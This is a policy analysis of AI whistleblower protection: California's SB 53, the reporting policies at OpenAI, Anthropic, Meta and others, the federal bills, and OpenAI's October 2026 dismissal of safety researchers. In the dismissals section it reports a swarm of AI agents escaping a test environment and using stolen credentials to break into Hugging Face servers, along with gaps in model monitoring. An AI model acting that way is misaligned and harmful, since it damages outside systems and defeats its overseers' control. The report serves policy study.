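A company that promises in its safety framework not to retaliate against whistleblowers could accidentally expose itself to the larger penalty. If it then retaliates, it has arguably broken its own framework, and the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million. Unfortunately, this gives cautious lawyers a reason to leave such promises out.

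### Did the law change company policies?

The main events came close together:

- **29 September 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53.
- **By 18 December 2025:** Anthropic publishes a policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out how it manages dangerous capabilities.
- **1 January 2026:** SB 53 takes effect.
- **12 January 2026:** OpenAI's revised Raising Concerns Policy carries this date.

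Anthropic published part of its whistleblowing policy less than twelve weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, when the law was about to take effect. It had also signed the EU's Code of Practice, which encourages publication. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes Anthropic as the first company to publish "without regulatory or scandal-driven pressure", which is hard to accept in full given these circumstances.

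AIWI's description is still partly right, because SB 53 requires an internal process and a notice to staff but not a public policy. Anthropic had also set up an anonymous line for these reports well before the legislature passed the bill, which the company supported. California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for the Assembly's final debate, reproduces Anthropic's letter, which lists "clear whistleblower protections" among the measures it welcomed. Given that support, Anthropic might well have published something without the law. My guess is that SB 53 affected when it published more than whether it did.

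The evidence is stronger for OpenAI, because its new policy names the Act. OpenAI tells staff they can use the Attorney General's hotline to report any failure by the company to comply with the Act, or "potentially catastrophic safety issues". The company would have had little reason to include this without SB 53.

The rest of the revision has several possible causes. AIWI had sent OpenAI a detailed critique of the 2024 policy, and *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (AIWI, 2026) finds that OpenAI fully or partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations. OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising the policy when the critique arrived. OpenAI also added an appendix based on EU whistleblower law, and Anthropic had just published its own policy. The dates alone don't show which of these influenced the revision, but the wording shows that SB 53 did.

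### OpenAI's policy, clause by clause

OpenAI's policy grew from three pages to 13. The table compares it with what SB 53 requires of a large developer.

| Subject | SB 53 | OpenAI, January 2026 | Relation to the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous channel | For covered employees | For all staff and contractors | Predates the law and goes further |
| AI concerns accepted | Catastrophic risks and violations of the Act | Any risk of harm to customers, third parties or society | Goes further |
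| Updates to the person who reported | Every month | Within 30 days for misconduct, no deadline for AI safety concerns | Incomplete on paper |
| Reports to officers and directors | Every quarter | When a case seems to need it | Incomplete on paper |
| External reports | Attorney General and federal authorities | Congress and any agency that enforces laws or may receive reports | Mostly predates the law, but the state hotline is new |
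| Notice of rights | On permanent display or sent every year | Mentions the Act and the hotline | No schedule for notices |
| Later check for retaliation | Not required | Possible 30–45 days after some cases close | Goes further |

The biggest improvement is that OpenAI employees can now take a concern about a legal but dangerous release to the compliance team, which can refer the concern to senior leaders or to the board's Safety and Security Committee. Under the 2024 policy, an objection to a lawful product launch went to the teams responsible for the subject.

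The compliance team can also decide that the right people are already dealing with the matter. OpenAI says the process is meant to make sure that decision makers have enough information, and is not a formal investigation. It may do little to help an employee who thinks the decision makers understand the danger and are ignoring it.

AIWI and the Future of Life Institute both credit OpenAI with promising to acknowledge reports within two business days and give an update within 30 days. But OpenAI's policy sets these deadlines only in its section on misconduct. For AI safety concerns, OpenAI promises only to give notice when the review has ended. SB 53 requires monthly updates on reports of catastrophic risks, which staff would probably file as safety concerns.

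An employee can partly get around this by reporting some AI safety concerns as misconduct. OpenAI lists a breach of its Preparedness Framework, its main safety policy, as an example of an AI safety concern. If that document serves as the framework SB 53 requires, breaching it is also a violation of law, which OpenAI treats as misconduct. Reporting the breach as misconduct would bring the deadlines and an investigation.

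SB 53 requires OpenAI to provide the updates, quarterly reports and notices, but it does not require the company to promise them in a public document, so these omissions do not show that OpenAI is breaking the law. AIWI accepts that OpenAI may do all of this in practice, but argues that not saying so leaves employees unsure what to expect.

Opening the channel to the whole workforce also helps protect reporters' anonymity. LawAI warns that a company could identify an anonymous reporter more easily if only a small group of covered employees could use the channel.

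The 2026 policy seems weaker than the 2024 policy in another respect. The 2024 policy forbade staff to try to identify anonymous callers. The 2026 policy instead assures users that OpenAI cannot see the hotline's metadata and will respect a request for anonymity. These assurances are useful, but they do not stop a manager from comparing a report with a list of who attended a meeting.

### What Anthropic published

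Anthropic's policy is narrower in subject. According to AIWI, it covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, and other violations fall under unpublished internal policies. The policy is open to employees, board members and, apparently, research partners, so it may cover some outside evaluators whom SB 53 leaves out.

Anthropic's staff can report anonymously through a system run by NAVEX, the company whose records Stubben and Welch studied. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was Jared Kaplan when Anthropic published the policy, or to Anthropic's president if they are about that officer. This could satisfy SB 53, which does not define a "reasonable" process. But LawAI warns that employees may hesitate to use a channel run by an executive whose decisions they might want to challenge.

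Anthropic goes beyond the statute by promising to monitor how well its policy works and to review it internally and externally. AIWI says no other frontier AI company had publicly made such a commitment. Anthropic has not committed to publishing the results. If it did, it would be the first AI company to reach AIWI's highest level of transparency.

Anthropic revised the policy early in 2026. In its answers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), it said the new version added reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. Asking informally could help staff who are unsure whether they have anything to report. But the index gives the March 2026 version zero for both acknowledging reports within seven days and giving feedback within three months. Outsiders cannot check whether Anthropic's unpublished policy contains the monthly updates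 that SB 53 requires.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The Future of Life Institute published its index in July 2026, using evidence collected up to 3 June. It scored whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10 on 29 points and gave zero where it had no information.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Breaches of its scaling policy only | Yes | No | No | No |
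| Change since late 2025 | Published and revised | Revised | None, by its own account | New protocol in preparation | No new answers |
| Overall score | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| Investigation process | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| AI-specific provisions | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Governance and quality checks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Outside OpenAI, the clearest sign of the law's influence is at Meta. The company told the Future of Life Institute that it was developing a protocol for reporting breaches of its AI safety framework and "any specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from catastrophic risk. This wording is almost identical to SB 53's. Illinois's SB 315 has a similar provision, so Meta may have had both laws in mind.

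The timing reflects less well on Meta, because SB 53 had been in force for months when the company described the protocol as unfinished. Its existing Integrity Line and general whistleblower policy may have been enough to comply, and it may not yet have crossed the computing threshold. Under the planned protocol, reports would go to an internal governance team, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk. Meta's answer does not mention the quarterly reports to directors that SB 53 requires of a large developer.

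Meta's treatment of Sarah Wynn-Williams also shows that SB 53 does little to protect people who speak publicly. According to the index, she faces a $50,000 fine each time she breaches an order not to promote her book or disparage Meta. She worked on public policy and told her story to the public, so SB 53 would probably not have protected her even if it had been in force when she left.

Google DeepMind reported no changes to its whistleblowing policy since the previous survey. Its earlier answers were fairly strong, and it may already have met SB 53's requirements. The law apparently did not lead it to publish the policy either.

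xAI did not answer the 2026 survey, so the institute reused its answers from late 2025. The company has said that staff can tell government agencies about "imminent threats to public safety", a narrower promise than SB 53's protection. Its score of 1.0 partly measures how little it has disclosed. There may be a better policy inside the company, but xAI has given outsiders no reason to think so.

The scores warrant some caution. Google DeepMind scored higher than OpenAI without publishing its policy because the index counts companies' own descriptions. OpenAI got zero for anonymous two-way reporting, although its policy says the Integrity Line lets the company communicate with anonymous reporters. The low scores for governance and quality checks are probably more informative. Almost none of these companies has shown that it measures whether its channel works. OpenAI's revised policy had been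 in place for nine months when the company dismissed staff in October 2026, and those employees could not have learned from the policy or its score how the policy would work in practice.

The French developer Mistral is a rough comparison for these companies because AIWI's campaign also asked it to publish a policy, but California's law is much less relevant to its staff. Mistral had not done so by June 2026. This is consistent with the law adding to the campaign's effect, although one company is a very small comparison group.

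### Critics and defenders

The criticism comes from two directions. Business groups thought SB 53 went too far, while advocates for whistleblowers thought late amendments had weakened it.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations argued that existing whistleblower law was strong and that one industry should not have its own rules. They also objected that "specific and substantial danger" is subjective, particularly in research, where experts often disagree about risk. They preferred a clear standard based on whether someone had broken the law.

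The business groups overstated the protection that existing law provides. They said that Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees who report safety violations or dangers to public health, but it covers fraud and breaches of securities rules. They also cited a California law on unsafe working conditions, which does not obviously help someone worried about people outside the company. Their point about uncertainty is better, and LawAI shares it. But the business groups would protect only reports of lawbreaking, while LawAI would like a lower threshold for danger, so that employees do not have to estimate whether 49 or 51 people might die.

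The September 2025 amendments addressed many of the industry's complaints. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the amendments removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, cut the maximum penalty for other violations from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. They also dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030. An earlier draft of the bill (California Legislature, 2025) would have offered the anonymous reporting channel to any employee.

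At least one change broadened the bill by lowering the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries in that earlier draft to more than 50 in the final version.

Removing contractors from SB 53's protections seems the hardest change to justify. A red-teamer on a six-month contract may know more about a model's dangers than most permanent staff, and the company can let them go by not renewing the contract. LawAI thinks some full-time contractors could persuade a court that they are employees. OpenAI's policy covers contractors, but it does not give them the same right to sue as the law would.

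Defenders of SB 53 can point to the gap in whistleblower protection that existed before it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee thought experts who warn about AI models clearly needed stronger protection, because the models are complex and opaque and regulators had little oversight of their development. Anthropic supported the bill, arguing that it would stop competition from pushing developers to weaken their safety and disclosure practices. Yet according to The Information, Anthropic and OpenAI had both earlier lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that such laws could expose trade secrets.

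LawAI's assessment is mixed but supports the Act's main idea. It finds that the Act greatly increases the number of safety problems employees can lawfully report, but that the penalties are weak and it is unclear which employees are covered. I find that persuasive. The narrow definition of a covered employee would matter less if the framework duties were detailed enough for other staff to recognise a violation.

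### The Attorney General and the data due from 2027

California law already required the Attorney General's office to run a whistleblower hotline and refer calls to the appropriate authority, and SB 53 lets covered employees use the hotline. OpenAI's policy links to the office's whistleblower page.

LawAI's criticism that the external channels guarantee neither anonymity nor confidentiality is too strong for the hotline. According to the Assembly committee's summary of existing law, the Attorney General must keep the caller's identity and the employer's name confidential during the initial review. SB 53 also exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests. However, the Attorney General can pass the reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after considering the risks to trade secrets and security, so an employee would reasonably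 want to know who might see the report after the initial review.

The Attorney General's office may find it harder to understand the reports than to receive them. LawAI says the office needs access to specialists who can evaluate catastrophic risks. Before the law passed, the Assembly's fiscal committee estimated that any staff hired to bring enforcement cases could cost the state's Department of Justice, which the Attorney General runs, at least the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. That could be less than a single Anthropic engineer is paid.

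*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, treats the handling of incident reports as one of the choices California still has to get right. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the study, has since joined the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers report critical safety incidents to that office, but SB 53 does not name it as a place for employees to report catastrophic risks. Employees can, however, report violations of law to the office under section 1102.5.

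The Attorney General's powers also depend on what the employee reports. If a developer has broken its framework or hidden an incident, the office can sue for penalties. If the employee reports a grave danger but no violation, LawAI sees no clear mandate for the office to intervene. The evaluator in the earlier example would have legal protection for such a report, but the Attorney General might be unable to stop the release.

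From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must report each year to the legislature and governor on the covered employees' reports the office has reviewed. The information must be anonymised and aggregated, and must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, security or an employee's confidentiality. The Office of Emergency Services must publish a separate annual report on critical safety incidents.

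The Act does not specify which figures the Attorney General must include. The figures Britain requires from prescribed persons would be a sensible minimum here too, although publishing them carries the same risk of identifying the company because there are so few developers.

The report also does not have to cover internal complaints, retaliation, or disclosures by employees like the billing engineer. Its first count cannot be compared with an earlier one, because California had no legal category for a covered employee's report before 2026. A first total of zero would be ambiguous, like any other count of reports. The quarterly reports that large developers must give their directors could help explain the total, but the Act does not require companies to publish them or send them to the state.

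## The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI and the federal bill

Around 1 October 2026, nine months after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information, while the researchers say they were doing their jobs. Much of the dispute concerns conversations with outside safety experts, which existing law hardly protects, and the main federal bill on AI whistleblowers would not change that.

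### The dismissals and what led up to them

In July OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into servers at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate, and METR published its report in late August. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. Balesni also worked on the investigation, and Wang was a programme manager on the safety team (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

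In September, OpenAI promised more outside scrutiny. Sam Altman called giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" a great idea, and on 29 September the company's president signed a White House accord committing developers to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The dismissals came two days later, as Koch (2026) points out in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece by supporters of AI whistleblowers.

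The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October. A week later the three researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, published their account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Across the letter and their posts on X, each described a different reason for being dismissed.

| | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | The researcher's reply |
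|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing material |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting, she had asked for its removal, and she told the executive within minutes |

On 9 October OpenAI replied that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, which it called a "significant breach of trust". In an internal memo, the company praised the three researchers' work and denied firing them for raising concerns, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), which summarises reports by TechCrunch and CNBC. A spokesperson alleged a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an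 outside evaluation group. OpenAI did not directly answer when TechCrunch asked which policies the researchers had broken.

More allegations emerged later in the month. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research. The suspected leak concerned model designs, according to *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (Free Press Journal, 2026). The researchers deny being the source of a September article in The Information about the design of OpenAI's newest models.

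Nobody disputes that OpenAI fired the three, that it cited their handling of information as the reason, or that Korbak and Balesni dealt with outside safety groups as part of their work. The two sides disagree about how far OpenAI had authorised those dealings and whether confidential information left the company without permission.

The researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with outsiders. In their letter, they say more cautiously that they do not believe they went beyond "the mandates of our jobs". The difference matters for Korbak, because it is hard to see how anyone could help METR investigate a security breach without telling it something that was not public. The real issue is probably what OpenAI had permitted, and the letter says that the company was still developing its policies for the investigation while it was under way.

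Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman on 29 October. They asked what the three dismissed employees had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, and requested answers by 13 November. OpenAI's oversight bodies do not appear to have replied publicly to the researchers. The company's memo accepted the main recommendations in the researchers' letter, which were to keep outside auditors, preserve the ability to monitor models, and support open discussion with outside safety researchers. The letter also asked for clear rules on how staff may work with outside organisations, which would be the most useful change for the people still at the company.

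### What the remaining staff could learn from it

The letter says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. It presumably draws on contact with some of them, but it is not a neutral source, and no survey of OpenAI's staff is available to check the claim. Fear would be reasonable even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, because employees can see the dismissals but not the evidence. Their estimate of q, the chance of retaliation as defined earlier, therefore goes up. An employer may have proper reasons for keeping the details of a dismissal private, but its staff will then guess at them.

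Before the dismissals, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, according to Korbak and colleagues. If staff organise another petition on safety, the number of signatures will be a crude measure of whether their willingness to speak out has changed.

Months before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to the House Democrats' letter, which cites The New York Times. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. OpenAI did not mention these warnings in its August reply to an earlier letter from Casar.

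On that account, the employees spoke up to people with the power to act and failed anyway. A ban on retaliation does not address this. SB 53's monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors might not have helped either, because they apply to reports made through the anonymous channel, not to conversations with executives. Better monitoring might have helped. Constantin reports that when OpenAI ran its new monitors on a replay of the breach, they raised the alarm more than 30 hours ahead, though engineers who build a monitor after an incident already know what to look for.

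### How the law would apply

If California law governs all three contracts, Korbak, Balesni and Wang could use section 1102.5. They also have a good argument that they were covered employees under SB 53, because Korbak and Balesni worked on evaluating and investigating dangerous model behaviour, and Wang helped lead the work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

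Any claim would have to start from a particular disclosure, since neither law protects people simply for working on safety or holding critical views. All three had posted on X in September about safety or slowing development, but neither law protects public posts. Balesni's discussions with board members and executives about keeping models monitorable seem the most promising basis for a claim. Korbak would need to identify something he told a manager about the Hugging Face incident. Wang did not report a danger when she promptly made her admission about the email, so she would have to rely on something else she had said.

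To be protected, the disclosure must also concern a subject the law covers. Agents that escape their developer's control and attack another company's servers resemble two of the dangers SB 53 lists, but the breach seems to have fallen far short of the Act's threshold for a catastrophe. A researcher would have a stronger claim under SB 53 if they had warned that the same failure could cause much greater harm next time. Section 1102.5 has no such threshold, and an employee who learns that the company's agents have broken into someone else's computers could reasonably suspect a violation of law. A warning that models are becoming harder to monitor is more difficult to fit under section 1102.5, unless OpenAI had promised in its safety framework to keep them monitorable.

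The researchers' biggest legal problem is that they made their disclosures to METR and Redwood Research, which are not public authorities and whose staff are neither managers nor employees of OpenAI. Both statutes refer to people with authority over the employee or to other employees, which weakens the argument that METR was acting for OpenAI because the company had asked it to investigate. Having "employee-like access" does not make an evaluator an employee. Federal trade secret law would not help much either, because its immunity for whistleblowers covers confidential disclosures about suspected lawbreaking to government officials and lawyers, not to independent evaluators.

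British law handles this situation better. Under the 1998 Act, a worker who tells an outsider through a procedure the employer has authorised is treated as having told the employer. If Korbak had worked in London, and OpenAI had authorised him to raise problems with METR, his messages might have counted as internal reports, with no further conditions to meet. A message to Greenblatt would qualify only if OpenAI had authorised that too.

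Even if the outside conversations were unprotected, an internal report could support a claim. As under Sarbanes-Oxley, the researcher would have to prove only that the report contributed to the dismissal, and OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have dismissed them anyway. If OpenAI could prove that the researcher leaked confidential information, it would have a strong reason for the dismissal.

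Several facts that are not public would therefore matter a great deal:

- whether OpenAI had a written rule against the conduct before it happened
- whether it had tolerated the same conduct from other staff
- whether the people who chose to dismiss the researchers knew about their internal reports
- what Balesni's managers had approved

OpenAI might present the automatic deletion of the Signal messages as concealment, while the researchers might call it an ordinary privacy setting. If the messages are gone, it will be harder for OpenAI to prove what they contained and for the researchers to show that they were harmless. Korbak says the company gave him its reason only orally, which could make it harder to prove that its explanation later changed.

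### When raising concerns is the job

Suppose instead that OpenAI had fired Korbak for something he told his own manager. The company might then argue that he was only doing his job, not blowing the whistle. American courts have accepted versions of this argument in several areas. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not protect statements that public employees make as part of their official duties. The 2001 *Huffman* ruling denied protection to federal employees who reported wrongdoing through normal channels as part of their normal duties. Under some wage and fraud statutes, courts have required compliance staff to step outside their usual role for their complaints to be protected.

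There is a practical reason for such a rule. An evaluator who reports a worrying test result every two weeks will always have made a report shortly before being dismissed, whatever the reason for the dismissal. If every report counts as a protected disclosure, the timing proves very little, and the employer faces a plausible retaliation claim whenever it dismisses a bad evaluator.

But a court can deal with this when it considers what caused the dismissal. Excluding the reports altogether removes protection from the people who are most likely to find a danger and best able to describe it. A duty-speech exclusion could also mean that a researcher loses his status as a whistleblower by defending himself against a charge of misconduct, as Korbak does when he says that talking to METR was his job.

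California has mostly solved the problem. Since 2014, section 1102.5 has expressly protected reports that are part of an employee's job, and in 2023 the state's Supreme Court held that it also protects a person who reports something the recipient already knows. The ruling matters in a safety team, where everyone may have seen the same test result. SB 53's whistleblower chapter has no equivalent provision on job duties. However, a court should be reluctant to read it as excluding reports made as part of the job, because it covers only staff who are responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents and would then protect almost nothing.

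Congress has been less consistent. Its 2012 reform restored protection for federal employees who report in the course of their duties, but those whose main job is to investigate and disclose wrongdoing must still meet an additional test of reprisal. The Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020 more simply defines a whistleblower to include someone who informs an employer as part of their job. That definition would also suit a statute on AI.

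### A disputed dismissal and a public resignation

In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

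Sayidali and colleagues argue that hardly anyone could prove such a dismissal was retaliation. That is a little too pessimistic about California, where an employee has to prove only that a protected report contributed to the dismissal. Her greater difficulty may have been showing that her report was protected. Harm to children from a consumer product would seldom meet SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, so she would probably have needed reasonable cause to believe that the launch broke a law. Believing only that it was dangerous might not have been enough.

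Jacob Coxon, by contrast, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning of existential risk from AI. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the warning went viral. A public warning is outside the channels that SB 53 protects, and someone who has already resigned has no job for the law to restore. The remaining legal risks come mainly from contracts, such as confidentiality terms and any promise not to criticise the company.

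Resigning is expensive because the loss of pay is certain. Suppose an engineer earning $557,000 a year gives up a year's pay and believes the warning has a 10% chance of leading to a fix. The engineer would have to value the fix at about $5.6 million, compared with $1.0 million for the internal report in the starting example. On these numbers, a public resignation is the better choice only if it is more than five times as likely to work as an internal report.

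A public resignation may sometimes influence companies. Shortly after Coxon's warning, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, and OpenAI joined Anthropic in pledging to do so. But companies also disclosed new incidents of agents breaching outside systems that month, so it is impossible to say how much the resignation contributed. A resignation letter cannot lawfully include confidential test results. It can alarm the public, but a regulator would need the evidence, and by then the person who had access to it has left.

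### What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would do

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S.1792) in May 2025 with senators from both parties. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the House version, H.R.3460. The bill would be the first federal law written to protect AI workers who report risks.

The bill covers lawbreaking and a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific" danger that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security. It also covers security weaknesses that could let foreign governments or others steal a model's weights. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes the coverage of dangers as the bill's most important feature, because it would protect reports like the one in LawAI's bioweapon example.

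Under the bill, a worker could report to the appropriate government officials or within the company. A worker who then faced retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor, and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. The remedies include reinstatement, double back pay and compensation for other losses, so the engineer who lost a year's pay could recover about $1.1 million. The procedure is roughly that of Sarbanes-Oxley, with the double back pay of Dodd-Frank. The option of going to court is important because the department's investigators upheld 3.6% of the early Sarbanes-Oxley complaints they resolved.

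Under the bill, workers could not sign these rights away, and employers could not force them to agree in advance to take disputes to private arbitration. This would target the part of OpenAI's old exit terms that could have stopped people from reporting to the government. The bill would not generally prevent a company from forbidding former staff to criticise it in the press.

In June 2026 Grassley and Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues say this version also covers contractors. The table compares the proposals with California law.

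| Situation | California law now | Federal proposals |
|---|---|---|
| A safety evaluator reports a lawful release that could kill 40 people | Not protected | Probably protected |
| A billing engineer reports a lawful release that could kill thousands | Not protected | Probably protected |
| A contractor reports either danger | Not protected | Probably protected under the June amendment |
| An employee tells METR or a newspaper | Not protected | Not protected |
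| A large developer must run an anonymous channel and reply to reports | Yes | No |

"Probably" is needed because of the phrase about failing to respond. An evaluator who discovers a danger and tells a manager the same day is reporting it before the company has had a chance to respond. An employer could argue that this first report does not qualify, although it is the one a safety programme most needs. Congress could avoid the argument by protecting reports of the danger itself.

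The bill would do little to resolve the October dispute. It might help Balesni show that his internal warnings concerned a covered subject, but METR would still not be a protected recipient. Bullock and Arnold defend the limit on recipients as a way to protect trade secrets, and a right to tell any watchdog group would be hard to limit. A narrower rule could protect reports to an evaluator the company has engaged, on subjects within the evaluator's task. The company already trusts that evaluator with its secrets, so the additional risk should be small. The White House accord makes such a rule more useful because it commits more companies to working with outsiders.

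The amendment gave the proposal its best chance of a vote, according to Sayidali and colleagues. Congress had not finished the defence bill by early December 2026. Prospects for separate AI legislation looked poor in the autumn, when Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. If Congress does not pass S.1792 or H.R.3460 before its term ends in early January 2027, both bills will lapse and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

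### Whether federal law would displace state protections

Congress can preempt state law, which means it can stop states from enforcing their own rules on a subject. A simple federal ban on retaliation would not normally do this, because a company can obey both the federal ban and a stricter state law. Broader bills that aim to replace state regulation of AI are the danger to SB 53. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Bullock and Arnold note that Obernolte had promoted the moratorium.

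A clause of that kind would probably leave section 1102.5 in force, since that section applies to every industry and does not regulate AI. SB 53's whistleblower chapter would be much more vulnerable because it applies only to frontier developers. Even if section 1102.5 stayed in force, it could lose much of its value. It protects the billing engineer in the earlier example because a developer that breaks its own safety framework now violates SB 53. If Congress displaced that duty without a similar replacement, breaking the framework might no longer violate any law, and the engineer would have no violation to report.

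The Great American AI Act, a sweeping bipartisan draft bill now under discussion, includes its own whistleblower protections. Its effect on California law would depend on how any preemption clause was worded and whether it exempted employment law. Federal whistleblower rights would not necessarily make up for what a broad clause removed. Bullock and Arnold consider it an advantage that Grassley's bill places no affirmative duties on companies. If Congress combined rights like those in Grassley's bill with broad preemption, more AI workers could sue after retaliation, but developers might no longer have to run an anonymous reporting channel, update the people who use it, or show their reports to directors.

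## How a national recipient body could inform AI employers

Regulators in Australia and Japan tell employers in general about their whistleblowing duties, and the EU's AI Office takes reports from AI staff. A single national body that does both for AI companies has been proposed but does not yet exist. It could start at low cost by writing to the companies to explain the law. But the letters can only describe duties already in the statute, and the body would have to check whether the letters had any effect.

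### What 30 past cases suggest

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied past whistleblowers to learn how to design a national recipient body. They randomly sampled 30 people from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one from the Government Accountability Project in Washington and the other from Wikipedia. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries.

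For each case, the researchers typically spent 90 to 180 minutes on interviews, news reports and academic work, and filled in 58 fields. These covered the whistleblower, the organisation, the wrongdoing, each stage of reporting and the person's apparent motives. When the sources lacked a detail, the researchers left the field blank and gave the resulting percentage as a range. For example, 15 people had a postgraduate degree and the education of five was unknown, so the share is 50–67%.

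| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| First report went outside the organisation | 50% |
| Last report went outside the organisation | At least 83% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Faced fear of retaliation as a deterrent | 43–83% |
| Faced doubt that anyone would act as a deterrent | 40–83% |
| Had at least partly moral motives | At least 87% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |

Half of these people first reported the problem inside the organisation, and most of them later reported it outside, which better internal reporting is supposed to prevent. Doubt that anyone would act seems to have been about as common as fear, as it was among American federal employees. At least two thirds made their first report within a year of discovering the problem. A year may be prompt for a long-running fraud, but an AI developer can release several models in that time.

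The study has serious limits, most of which Beri and Baker point out. Everyone in the sample eventually succeeded in reporting, so the study can't compare them with colleagues who stayed silent. The cases came from lists of famous whistleblowers, which leave out problems that a manager quietly fixed. The low figure for anonymity is probably an artefact, since anonymous people seldom become famous. With only 30 cases, a finding of 50% is compatible with a true figure from about 33% to 67%, even if the lists were representative. The median organisation had about 38,000 employees and 43% were in government, so most were not much like an AI lab.

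Two of Beri and Baker's ten recommendations are to pay whistleblowers a large share of any penalty and to set penalties high enough to outweigh the gain from breaking the law. They would also ban retaliation, offer witness protection where there are threats of violence (four of the 30 had received death threats), accept anonymous tips and secure the office's computers. The remaining four are to staff the office properly, publicise it through press releases and mandatory training, build trust through public endorsements, and advise people who are unsure whether to report.

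The case for rewards comes mainly from economic theory and experiments. Only 27% of the sample had a financial motive, but only four people had used a formal process that could have paid them, which is too few to show whether rewards work. A British AI body could not easily adopt the idea, because it would have no penalties to share with whistleblowers if it could not impose them. The government's open consultation, *Whistleblowing*, proposes a reward scheme at the Serious Fraud Office for people who report economic crimes, which would not help an engineer who wants to report a worrying result from a bioweapons test.

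None of the ten recommendations is about telling employers what the law requires. The closest is mandatory training, which employers would presumably have to arrange. The omission makes sense because the paper is about how a government office can attract tips. A letter to employers is instead meant to get problems fixed before anyone needs to tip off the government, so if it worked, the office might well receive fewer tips.

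### Standards for the body itself

The best practice guide by Ganz and Koch, which the AI Whistleblower Initiative published, sets standards for any agency that receives AI disclosures:

- It has technical AI expertise, or ready access to it.
- It keeps reports and identities confidential, and accepts anonymous reports.
- It regularly publishes the number of cases, their outcomes and the time it took to process them.
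- Independent fact-finders oversee investigations, with clear deadlines and a chance for the whistleblower to contribute.
- It acknowledges reports and gives substantive feedback within fixed periods. The guide cites the EU's seven days and three months.

Ganz and Koch justify the deadlines by arguing that without them, people will assume nothing will happen, which they call the main deterrent to whistleblowing. They also say that an agency with the power to act is as important as protection for the people who report to it.

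British prescribed persons don't have to include in their annual reports how long they took to deal with disclosures. A new AI body could publish these times voluntarily.

A three-month deadline is too slow for a report about a model that the company plans to release in three weeks. The body's reporting form should ask whether a release or another irreversible step is coming, and when. Staff could then deal with those reports within a day or two and keep the three-month deadline for the rest.

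Good procedures also have to work for people under great strain. A review will examine whether Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) followed required standards and its own procedures in its dealings with a whistleblower who died by suicide, according to Law360's *FCA Sets Scope Of Review Into Its Treatment Of Whistleblower*. Beri and Baker cite a study of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers in which 13 reported stress-related health problems such as panic attacks and insomnia.

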